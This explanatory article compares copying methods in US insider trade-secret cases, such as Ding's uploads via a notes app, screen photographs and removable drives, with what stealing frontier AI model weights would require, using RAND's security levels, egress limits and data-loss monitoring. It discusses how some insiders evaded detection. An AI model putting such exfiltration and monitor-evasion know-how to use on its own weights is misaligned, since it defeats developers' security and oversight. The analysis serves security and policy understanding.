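# Copying methods in insider trade-secret cases and their limits for stealing model weights

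## What is a weight file, and what is an insider trade-secret case?

Insider theft of trade secrets is the taking of confidential business information by someone with authorised access to the owner's systems or premises, such as an employee, a contractor or a member of a partner's staff. The Economic Espionage Act has made such theft a federal crime in the United States since 1996. Court papers filed under the Act describe insiders uploading files to personal cloud accounts, pasting text into note-taking apps, photographing screens and carrying drives off the premises. They typically took documents, designs and source code.

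A thief might also want the weights of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time. Weights are the learned numbers that make the model work, and they are stored in files that can run to terabytes. Whether the methods in the court papers could move such a file depends partly on its size and on who has access to it.

### Why a copy of the weights is enough

The model behind a chatbot is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the calculation and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. The weights are the final values of those numbers. To answer a question, a computer loads the weights into memory, converts the question into numbers and works through the calculation, which it can do without the developer's servers.

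Whoever holds the weight files can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, listed only two other things a thief would need. One is computing power, which it priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The other is the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights are used in the calculation, and a thief might work that out from the structure of the weights themselves. The per-token price spreads the cost of hardware over many users, and a thief would still have to find machines with enough memory to hold the whole model. Even so, stealing and running a model would cost far less than training one. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and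 usage limits.

The size of the file follows from a short formula:

file size in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the numbers a model learns in training. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). At two bytes each, the same model takes up 2 TB, and at half a byte, 500 gigabytes (GB). Using more bytes records each number more precisely. Developers often round the numbers to fewer bytes to make a model cheaper to run, at some risk to quality, so one model may exist as several files of different sizes. These sizes exclude the labels the software uses to place each number, but the labels are tiny by comparison.

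Developers often keep the parameter counts of their leading models secret, so outsiders have to estimate them. RAND relied on an estimate that put GPT-4's weights in the terabytes, and noted that the ratio of parameters to storage can be checked against open-weight models, whose developers have published the files. A thousand documents of one megabyte each come to 1 GB, a thousandth of the size of the trillion-parameter file. RAND counted the large size of weight files as an advantage for the defender, because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

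### Two federal offences

Under US law, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) quotes the full definition, which covers scientific and technical information, programs and codes, however the owner stores them. A closely guarded weight file seems to fit this definition easily, but the weights of an open-weight model do not, since anyone can download them.

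The general offence is theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of Title 18 of the US Code. It carries a maximum prison term of 10 years. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received the secret, intended it to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress adopted this broader wording in 2012, after an appeals court had read the earlier text to cover only products that a company sold or otherwise put on the market. The change matters for AI because a developer may sell the use of a model as a service without ever selling the model itself.

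The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provision, section 1831, requires that the defendant intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, and it raises the maximum prison term to 15 years. Prosecutors need not show an intent to injure the owner or a link to commerce, and the benefit can be strategic or reputational rather than economic. A foreign employer alone does not satisfy the test. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, repeats the statute's definition of a foreign instrumentality as an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. An engineer who takes designs to a private start-up abroad may therefore have committed theft of trade secrets but not economic espionage.

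Both sections list the same acts, including copying, sketching, photographing, downloading, uploading and sending. The list is long because someone can steal information while the owner still has it. The Justice Department has even argued that memorising a secret can count, if the other elements of the offence are present. That reading clearly matters for a formula or a design idea, but no one could memorise a weight file of a trillion numbers.

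Attempt and conspiracy carry the same penalties as the completed crime. Courts have held that neither charge requires the information to be a real trade secret, as long as the defendant believed it was. A conviction for attempt or conspiracy is weak evidence that a copying method worked.

### How much each court document proves

Descriptions of an insider's conduct in court papers rest on very different degrees of proof, and that difference easily disappears when a news story repeats a detail from an indictment.

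A federal case may begin with a criminal complaint, which an investigator swears before a magistrate judge. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the authorities can arrest a person on a complaint before any grand jury has found probable cause. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against Hongjin Tan, whom an FBI agent accused of trade-secret theft in Oklahoma, had an affidavit attached to supply the facts. Such affidavits have a limited purpose. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Complaint* from a trade-secret investigation states that it is meant only to show probable cause.

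An indictment is an accusation that no defence lawyer has yet tested, though it can read like a finding because it may give dates, file counts and the name of the app that an employee used. It comes from a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, who meet in private and decide whether there is probable cause to put someone on trial, according to the U.S. Courts' *Types of Juries*. The Federal Judicial Center notes that they hear the prosecutor's evidence without the potential defendant present.

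Most cases never reach trial, since more than 90 percent of federal defendants plead guilty, according to the U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases*. A plea is strong evidence for whatever the defendant admitted, often in a written statement of facts. But prosecutors may drop charges in return, and the conduct behind a dropped charge remains an allegation.

If the case goes to trial, the jury must find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt to convict, and Rule 31 (*Jury Verdict*) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires its verdict to be unanimous. A guilty verdict establishes that the prosecution proved every element of the offence, but it may not establish exactly how the information travelled, because a single count can cover stealing, copying and possessing the same secret. An acquittal establishes only that the government did not meet its burden of proof, so the copying may still have happened.

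Civil suits require less proof than criminal cases. Since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a trade secret has been able to sue in federal court without waiting for a prosecutor. The company's complaint gives only its own account of what a former employee or rival did. If the suit reaches a jury, the company needs to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. A settlement can end the suit without any finding on the facts.

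### Access, copy, exit

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, illustrates what insiders are usually accused of taking, even at an AI company. It lists seven categories of trade secrets, covering specifications for Google's own AI chips, documents on the machines built around them, designs for the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and similar material on networking hardware. All seven concern the equipment on which Google trains and runs large models, and none consists of model weights.

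Engineers need such documents to do their jobs, so copies spread. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, observed that this knowledge is held on developers' hard drives, in documentation, in messages and in people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Weights can be centralised on secured servers, according to the study, but some developers may not have done this. RAND's 2024 report places server-only storage at the second of its five security levels, which implies that a company at the first might have weights on ordinary work devices.

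An insider who wants a file has to get through three steps, and a weight file can stop the insider at any of them.

An insider needs access to the weights before copying them, and employees have different levels of access. An employee may be able to query a model without being able to read the file that holds its weights. RAND pointed out that most work involving weights does not require flexible read access to the whole set, so a developer can place a restrictive software interface between staff and the file.

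Next, the insider has to copy the weights. The copy may be on another server inside the company's network, where the company still controls it. The destination needs enough space, which is easy to find for a design document but harder for several terabytes of weights.

The last step is getting the copy out of the protected system. Security engineers call this outward flow of data egress, and many defences operate here. Data-loss prevention software logs, flags or blocks transfers of company files. According to the Ding indictment, Google's system monitored and logged certain transfers. Logging can leave a trail for investigators, but it doesn't stop a transfer as blocking does. An egress limit caps how much data can leave in a given time. If a system lets out no more than 10 GB a day, a folder of a thousand one-megabyte documents could leave in under three hours, while a 1 TB weight file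 would need 100 days.

With documents, the steps tend to happen together. The file is already open on a laptop that goes home every evening, and a phone photograph of the screen copies it and takes it outside the employer's systems at the same moment. Both offences cover a person who copies a secret without authorisation, so the crime can be complete while the copy is still in the building. A conviction therefore does not by itself prove that a method got anything out. A copying method is the means by which an insider moves information out of the employer's control, so evidence that one worked has to show that the information left that control.

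### RAND's vocabulary for weight theft

Much of the language companies and policymakers use to discuss weight theft comes from the same RAND report. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts from national security, the security industry and frontier AI companies, then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of reaching or removing weights, in nine categories. Most of the categories concern hacking, compromised suppliers or physical intrusion. One, which RAND calls human intelligence, covers bribery, extortion and placing a recruit inside the company. For most of the vectors, the researchers found a real attack on some digital system in which the technique had succeeded, and for the rest they relied on what the experts told them or on analogous cases.

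The report sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Amateurs make up OC1, and professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts make up OC2. OC3 groups criminal syndicates and industrial spies with insiders such as disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of the world's leading cyber powers, and OC5 the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, mirror these classes, and a system at a given level should be likely to stop the matching class of attacker, though at SL5 RAND goes no further than saying that a developer could plausibly claim it. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relabel the levels WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a parallel scale for know-how.)

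Insiders therefore first appear in the middle of the scale. RAND says that SL2 does not address them and lists them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. The experts disagreed about much, especially what it would take to stop states, but they broadly agreed that insiders were a serious danger. However, their estimates of each attack's feasibility are averaged judgements, not based on counts of incidents. The OC classes describe the capacity of a whole operation, so a disgruntled engineer acting alone belongs in OC3, while the same engineer working for a major intelligence service would be part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, which would have the service's tools and money as well as the access the employer granted.

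## How did insiders send files out over the network?

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, took confidential documents using a company laptop, a note-taking app and a personal cloud account. His lawyers could have challenged the government's account of how he copied the files at trial, but they mostly disputed what the files were worth and what he intended to do with them. The case is therefore good evidence about the method, even though the judge later threw out half of the convictions.

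### From a notes app to a personal account

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's superseding indictment, the job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the AI models they supported. Prosecutors alleged that Google limited the documents at issue to staff whose duties related to them. His lawyers argued that the limits were loose because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

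Ding's copying grew out of a habit of taking notes. The Wire China, a news magazine that published a long account of the trial, reported that he took copious notes from his first day at Google, using the Notes app on his company MacBook. Some had nothing to do with engineering, including a summary of a self-help book. For his technical notes, he took text or screenshots from Google's internal website and saved them in the app, so at that point the copies were still on a Google laptop.

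Ding converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them over Google's network to a personal Google account. The first upload, on 21 May 2022, contained 129 files. He did the same in each of the next two months, uploading nearly 600 documents, and continued from time to time until 2 May 2023. He was looking for another job when he started. That May he had a video call with the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, which in June offered him the job of chief technology officer.

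Ding sent the documents to his personal account on a Google service, so Google's servers may have held them both before and after the theft. The transfer changed who controlled the copy. Google could suspend Ding's work account and lock his laptop remotely, and eventually did both. He held the personal account as a customer, and the FBI used a search warrant to get its contents.

Google monitored uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, but the superseding indictment alleges that Ding's method helped him avoid immediate detection. A member of Google's security team testified that the method made the copying harder for the company's software to flag. The logs still recorded the uploads, and Google found them at the end of December 2023, after a tip about Ding's activities in China.

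In August 2023, Ding also uploaded a product demonstration video from his work computer to his personal account and made it viewable to anyone with the link. He was applying to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investment programme, on behalf of Zhisuan, a company he was founding to build AI computing systems. A MiraclePlus executive watched the video three days later, according to logs that The Wire China described. Prosecutors alleged that the video showed Ding explaining a product that was actually Google's technology.

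On 2 December, while he was in China, Ding uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account. Google noticed and questioned him, and he signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy of its confidential information. Later that month, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

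### How many files did Ding take?

Reports of the case give numbers from 500 to 14,000. Most of the gap comes from what each number counts.

The US Department of Justice's original *Indictment* (2024) alleged uploads of more than 500 unique files. Eleven months later, the superseding indictment alleged more than 1,000, for the same account and dates. Both figures are minimums, so they are consistent, but neither indictment explains the increase. The superseding indictment also widened the case from four trade secrets to seven categories.

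Prosecutors later gave an exact count of 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. But when the trial opened, Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported a prosecutor as saying that Ding had transferred over 14,000 *files*. These were almost certainly pages, since the number matches the page estimate and is eleven times the government's document count. Either the prosecutor or the reporter could have made the mistake.

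The charges covered only part of this material. The government identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets, and The Wire China reported 2,425 pages of alleged secrets. That would explain why the Justice Department's press release mentions "more than two thousand pages" and not 14,000.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | Files in the first personal account | US Department of Justice, first indictment (allegation) |
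| More than 1,000 | Files in the same account | U.S. Department of Justice, superseding indictment (allegation) |
| 1,255 | Documents uploaded, 2022 to 2023 | Government count, in Courthouse News |
| About 14,000 | Pages in those documents | Government estimate, in Courthouse News |
| 105 | Documents alleged to be trade secrets | Government case, in Bloomberg Government |
| 2,425 | Pages alleged to contain trade secrets | The Wire China |
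| 66 | Files sent to a second account in December 2023 | The Wire China |

Neither indictment gives the size of the uploads in bytes. The uploads included 4,374 screenshots, which are usually larger than text. At a generous one megabyte per page, 14,000 pages come to 14 GB. That is about 1.4% of a 1 TB weight file, and Ding's uploads were spread over almost a year.

### What the jury and the judge decided

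Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told the jury, "Yes, Linwei took notes," and the defence described them as personal notes that helped him retain what he had learned at work. The defence also argued that the documents weren't trade secrets. Krsulich said that Google had already disclosed much of the technology in patents, and that one of the items it had labelled confidential was a picture of a cartoon. She compared taking a document to taking one piece of a complex puzzle because, she said, the value came from the billions Google had spent on its infrastructure.

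Expert witnesses disagreed about how useful the documents would have been to Ding. The government's experts testified that the documents would let him skip large parts of the design process for an AI supercomputer, according to the prosecutor's closing argument in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, thought it very implausible that anyone could use the 105 documents to replicate even parts of Google's system. There would be much less to dispute about the usefulness of stolen weights, because a model is already built, whereas engineers have to understand a design document and then build something from it.

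To show intent, prosecutors relied heavily on dates, arguing that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors in China asked for more technical detail. They offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anybody, or that he had opened the notes after uploading them. The defence also had to address a WeChat exchange from August 2022, in which Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell the company's software group about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not confidential once a person had left the job.

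On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they believed were stolen trade secrets, so they had to consider the documents individually as well as by category.

The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. Judge Vince Chhabria was troubled by the timing. Ding had uploaded the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the autumn of 2023. Prosecutors argued that he committed the same crime a second time when he downloaded the files to his own computer that December. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria said he didn't understand how moving material that Ding had already stolen "to a different medium" could be theft, according to Courthouse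 News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. On that view, the crime was complete once the files reached Ding's personal account.

In June, Judge Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he "surreptitiously uploaded" the secrets, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). So the judge, like the jury, accepted the prosecution's account of how Ding got the files out.

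On 20 August, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage but let the seven theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Chhabria wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", and only from September 2023, according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description fits the lone insider in RAND's OC3 class far better than a state operation, yet Ding still got over a thousand documents out.

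On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. The maximum prison term was ten years for each count. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reported nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

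The sanctions in that headline came on 19 October 2026 and covered five Chinese entities. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, two of its venture funds and a partnership wholly owned by one of the funds. A MiraclePlus affiliate had agreed to invest in Zhisuan in return for 7 percent of the company. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, but do not freeze their assets. The executive branch imposed them under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the State Department had first used in February, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The jury had tried only Ding and did not decide whether MiraclePlus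 took part in the theft or knew of it.

### Source code at Tesla and Goldman Sachs

Ding took documents that he had converted page by page. Other engineers have uploaded source code, the text of computer programs, in bulk.

Tesla alleged in a 2019 civil complaint that Guangzhi Cao, an engineer on its Autopilot driver-assistance system, had uploaded more than 300,000 files and directories to his personal iCloud account. Cao then left for the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. He denied stealing anything, but in his answer to the complaint he admitted putting compressed copies of Autopilot source code in his iCloud account. They settled in 2021, with Cao paying Tesla, and no court ruled on the claim.

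Cao's file count is more than 200 times Ding's, but file counts are a poor measure of data volume because software projects contain huge numbers of small text files. At an assumed ten kilobytes each, 300,000 files come to 3 GB, which is less than the generous estimate for Ding's 1,255 documents.

In a 2021 complaint, Tesla accused another software engineer, Alex Khatilov, of starting to copy files from its internal network to his personal Dropbox account within three days of joining the company. Tesla alleged that he took more than 6,000 scripts, which are short programs that automate parts of its business. Khatilov told reporters that he had moved them by accident. A judge ordered him to return the files while the suit went on, but that order did not decide whether he had stolen them.

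The evidence is much firmer in the case of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who worked on Goldman Sachs's high-speed trading system. According to the federal appeals court's 2012 opinion in *United States v. Aleynikov*, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the system's source code to a server in Germany on his last day at the bank in June 2009, and later downloaded the code at home in New Jersey. After his arrest, prosecutors put the data at about 32 megabytes, roughly the size of ten phone photographs.

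A federal jury convicted Aleynikov in 2010. The appeals court reversed the convictions, partly because Goldman had built the system for its own use and had no plans to sell it. That ruling prompted Congress to broaden the trade-secret statute in 2012. New York prosecutors charged him again under state law, and in 2018 the state's highest court upheld a conviction for unlawful use of secret scientific material. The court held that an upload can make a "tangible" copy, since the code took up physical space on the server's drive. Both appeals were about which laws, if any, he had broken by sending the code out, not whether he had sent it.

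Prosecutors alleged that Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer, used personal email to send himself company files hidden inside a digital picture of a sunset. A jury convicted him in 2022 of conspiracy to commit economic espionage.

### What the transfers depended on

The first half of Ding's method, pasting into a notes app, works only for material that a person can read on a screen. Ding could select a paragraph or capture a diagram, and the copy was about as useful to an engineer as the original. This step would not work for a weight file, because only software can use weights and a trillion numbers are too many to move through a notes app in practice.

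An insider with model weights on a laptop could in principle upload them to a cloud account, as Cao did with code. Cloud accounts accept almost any kind of file, whether or not a person can read it. Cao uploaded compressed archives and did not need to display the code on a screen to copy it. File size, connection speed and the employer's controls would limit an upload of weights.

The harder condition to meet may be having a laptop that can reach both the secret files and the internet. Ding's company MacBook could open the secret documents and reach his personal account, which is normal for engineers, who read internal documents and use the internet all day. If a company keeps its weights only on protected servers, as at RAND's second security level, an employee has to get them onto a connected device before using any of these methods.

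The transfers were also small compared with everything else on the network. The Wire China reported from the trial that Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads on company devices recorded six million events a day. Ding's first batch of 129 files, counted as one event each, would have been about one in every 46,000 of a day's events. Sending a model's weights might produce only a few events, since a developer can store a whole model in a few very large files, but the amount of data would be unusual. One terabyte is about 31,000 times what prosecutors said Aleynikov sent to Germany, and an employee has few ordinary reasons to send anything close to that much data to a personal account.

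Documents have another advantage for a thief: even some of them are worth having. By the time Ding had uploaded nearly 600 documents in the summer of 2022, he already had 55 of the 105 that the government would later call trade secrets. If Google had stopped him then, he would still have kept those 55, each readable on its own. Half of a weight file is worth far less, because a model normally uses all of its layers to produce an answer, and the output would be useless with half of them missing.

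## How did insiders carry information out with cameras, drives and laptops?

Insiders have taken information out with phone cameras and removable drives, and some have kept or carried off whole computers. Software can log an upload as it crosses the employer's network, but a phone camera need not touch the employer's equipment, and a removable drive plugs into a single computer. The evidence is more mixed than in Ding's case. Several of these people pleaded guilty, while the case against others rests on an indictment or a company's own complaint.

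### Photographs of a screen

On 18 February 2026, a federal grand jury in San Jose indicted three engineers who lived together: Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her younger sister Soroor Ghandali. The 14 counts cover conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and destroying evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). The account below is the prosecution's.

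Samaneh worked on chip security at Google, where Soroor was an intern in the spring of 2022. Khosravi applied to Google more than forty times without getting a job, and in April 2022 he joined a San Diego chip company. The indictment calls it Company 2 but names its Snapdragon chips, which are a Qualcomm brand. The Hacker News reported that Khosravi worked at Qualcomm and that Soroor went on to Intel. That would make Intel the indictment's Company 3, where both sisters later had jobs.

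Their first method resembled Ding's. The US Department of Justice alleges that Samaneh sent more than 300 Google files to a foreign messaging platform between August 2021 and July 2023, or about three a week. Soroor allegedly sent more than 35 during her roughly three-month internship. The files went to channels with titles such as "Samaneh's Project" and "Soroor's Project". The files concerned the security of Google's Tensor chip, the processor in its Pixel phones, and included design specifications, threat models and training material on the chip's components.

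The family seems to have used the channels as a shared folder. Prosecutors say Google files reached a personal laptop in the home and then the work laptops that two other chip companies had issued to Khosravi and Soroor. In July 2023, four of the documents Samaneh was uploading were on Soroor's Company 3 laptop within four days of the first upload.

The photographs began after Google had questioned Samaneh about the uploads and cut off her access. From 23 August 2023 until March 2024, her iPhone captured images of Khosravi's computer screens, which showed confidential material from his employer, Company 2. It took about 20 in the first two days. Samaneh had never worked for Company 2, but she needed only a view of Khosravi's screen because he had access to the material.

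On 6 December 2023, between about 10:30 and 11:15 p.m., someone used the phone to take about 24 photographs of screens showing confidential Snapdragon material, some of it about the chips' security design. That is about one photograph every two minutes. The couple flew to Iran the next day. On 16 December, while they were there, someone opened about 19 of the pictures on Samaneh's MacBook.

Khosravi had signed a company policy that prohibited employees from taking work devices to Iran or using them there. The photographs let the couple read the material without his work laptop. But the indictment also accuses him of opening or downloading other Company 2 documents during the trip, so the camera was not his only way to access chip secrets from Iran.

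When the FBI searched the home in March 2024, it seized a personal laptop that held more than 800 photographs of screens showing Google or Company 2 material. The indictment does not include a count for each company or a count of the images that showed trade secrets. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* refers to "hundreds of computer screens", which must mean displayed pages rather than separate machines. Prosecutors describe the photography as a way to hide the copying from the employers.

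Only one of the twelve theft counts appears to rest on photographs, though they featured more prominently in the headlines. That count concerns the pictures that the couple allegedly carried to Iran. Ten others concern Google files that the sisters uploaded, or copies that reached the work laptops.

Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets*, and a magistrate judge released all three defendants on bond. NDTV's *3 Iranian Techies Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From US Companies* reported not-guilty pleas from all three. The obstruction count carries up to 20 years in prison, and each of the other counts carries up to 10.

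An earlier case involved both a camera and a hard drive. In January 2019, federal prosecutors charged Jizhong Chen, a hardware engineer on Apple's self-driving car project, with theft of trade secrets. According to the criminal complaint, a colleague reported seeing him take pictures in the project's secure workspace with a wide-angle lens. Apple's investigators then found more than 2,000 files of confidential material on his personal equipment, including manuals, schematics and diagrams. The complaint also said that Chen had backed up his work computer to a personal hard drive. Much of the material may therefore have come from ordinary file copying, even though the colleague reported only the photography.

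### Drives and memory cards

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. He left in January 2016 to start a business that Uber soon bought. In a 2017 civil complaint against Uber, Waymo alleged that he had downloaded more than 14,000 files (9.7 GB) from a design server to his work laptop on 11 December 2015. About 2 GB concerned lidar, the laser sensors that a self-driving car uses to map its surroundings. Three days later, according to Waymo, he connected a memory card to the laptop for about eight hours.

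The card was in the machine for eight hours, but the copying itself probably took far less time. At a modest 20 megabytes per second, 9.7 GB would take about eight minutes to copy. The files averaged only about 0.7 megabytes each.

No jury ever ruled on these well-known figures. In May 2017, the judge in the civil case wrote that the evidence indicated Levandowski had possessed over 14,000 confidential Waymo files, but he was deciding only on a temporary order. Uber settled during the trial in 2018. The next year, prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to one count, which concerned a single internal document tracking the project's progress, and prosecutors dropped the other 32. He also admitted in his plea agreement that he had downloaded thousands of project files before he left. The judge sentenced him to 18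 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it.

Hongjin Tan's case is smaller, but the copying is better established because he pleaded guilty. Tan researched battery materials at the oil company Phillips 66 in Oklahoma. In December 2018, he copied hundreds of files to a thumb drive and then resigned. The company escorted him out, and later that day he brought the drive back, saying he had forgotten to return it. An examination showed that someone had deleted five documents from it. FBI agents found the same five on an external hard drive at his home, so getting the thumb drive back had not given the company back control of its information. Tan entered his plea in November 2019, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison and ordered him to pay $150,000 in restitution.

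Haitao Xiang worked as an imaging scientist for the agricultural company Monsanto and its software subsidiary. In June 2017, the day after he left the job, officials stopped him at an airport with a one-way ticket to China but let him board his flight. The FBI later found a copy of a single valuable piece of company software on a micro SD card, which is about the size of a fingernail. The software was the Nutrient Optimizer, an algorithm for advising farmers. The authorities arrested Xiang when he returned to the United States in 2019. He pleaded guilty in January 2022 to conspiracy to commit economic espionage and received a 29-month sentence.

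Chenguang Gong pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade-secret technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Engineer Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secret Technology*. He had worked for a company in southern California for only a few months, and in the spring of 2023 he moved more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices.

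Unlike a camera, a drive connects to a computer that the employer may control, so the employer can block it. In a civil suit filed in 2025, Intel said it had told Jinfeng Luo, a software engineer, that his job would end on 31 July 2025. It alleged that on 23 July he tried to copy a file from his work laptop to an external drive and that the company's controls stopped him. But five days later, Intel claimed, he connected a different storage device and copied nearly 18,000 files over about three days. Some were labelled "Intel Top Secret", which is a company marking, not a government classification. Intel asked for at least $250,000 in damages.

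According to Intel's complaint, which is only one side's account, the company's software blocked one transfer but let the same employee copy thousands of files a few days later. Intel could count those files afterwards, so the second transfer left records. Google's systems likewise detected Soroor Ghandali's download of internal files to a personal USB drive in June 2022 only after it had happened, according to the indictment. The FBI later found Google documents on an external hard drive in Samaneh and Khosravi's bedroom closet, though the indictment does not explain how they got there.

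### From one laptop to another

An insider can also send files directly to a nearby computer. Xiaolang Zhang, who designed circuit boards for Apple's self-driving car, used AirDrop, Apple's short-range wireless file-sharing feature. He took paternity leave in April 2018 and travelled to China. When he returned, he told his manager that he was leaving Apple and planned to work for Xpeng, the carmaker that Cao also joined. According to the criminal complaint, he admitted to Apple's investigators that he had sent files from his work devices to his wife's laptop. The files totalled about 24 GB, according to news reports of the complaint.

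That is more than twice Levandowski's 9.7 GB, but the charge against Zhang focused on a 25-page document with the schematics of a circuit board. He also admitted taking hardware from Apple's lab, including two circuit boards and a small server. He pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets in August 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison and ordered him to pay about $147,000 in restitution.

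Chang Liu worked on iPhone electronics at Apple for eight years before leaving on 22 January 2026 to join OpenAI, which was developing its own consumer device. In a civil case, Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) alleges that he failed to return at least one work laptop. Within hours of leaving, according to the complaint, he messaged Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, a former colleague who was still at Apple, "I still have another computer". Apple alleges that he meant to use it to look at confidential information.

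A work laptop can also give access to files stored elsewhere, since the employer's systems may recognise it as a trusted device. Apple says it disables access to its network storage when an employee leaves. But it alleges that around 9 February, Liu discovered he could still get in because of a previously unknown fault in how the system checked users' identities. He allegedly downloaded dozens of files over several weeks while working for OpenAI. One compilation had more than a thousand pages, and another file explained how to make and test the main circuit boards in Apple's hardware. Apple has since fixed the fault.

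The complaint does not plainly say that Liu made the downloads on the unreturned laptop, though it mentions a program on his side that allowed the access. Apple also accuses him of using Peng's work computer, which was already signed in to the network, while she still worked at Apple and he did not. The downloads went over the network, so Liu's case only partly belongs with the physical methods. If Apple's account is true, a person could keep much of an insider's access after losing the job.

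Apple also claims that hardware left its offices. It alleges that Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who became OpenAI's chief hardware officer, told job candidates to bring parts such as batteries and circuit boards to their interviews.

The court has not decided whether any of this happened. OpenAI said it was not aware of any evidence that the complaint had merit, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). The Straits Times' *Apple says OpenAI is destroying evidence in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered the defendants to hand over some records early, including forensic copies of devices they had already made. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports two experts'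 findings from that order. Apple's expert concluded that in March 2026 Liu had used a file containing Apple trade secrets, while the defendants' expert found no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform. Both findings could be true, since an engineer can use a file without giving it to an AI system. Judge Davila declined to weigh the experts' findings on whether anyone had deleted evidence.

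OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed material and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, as Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*. This agreement is not an admission that OpenAI had the material. The two companies were still exchanging filings at the end of November, according to AppleInsider's *Blatant theft of Apple's trade secrets by OpenAI detailed in latest suit* (2026).

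### What a camera misses and a drive copies

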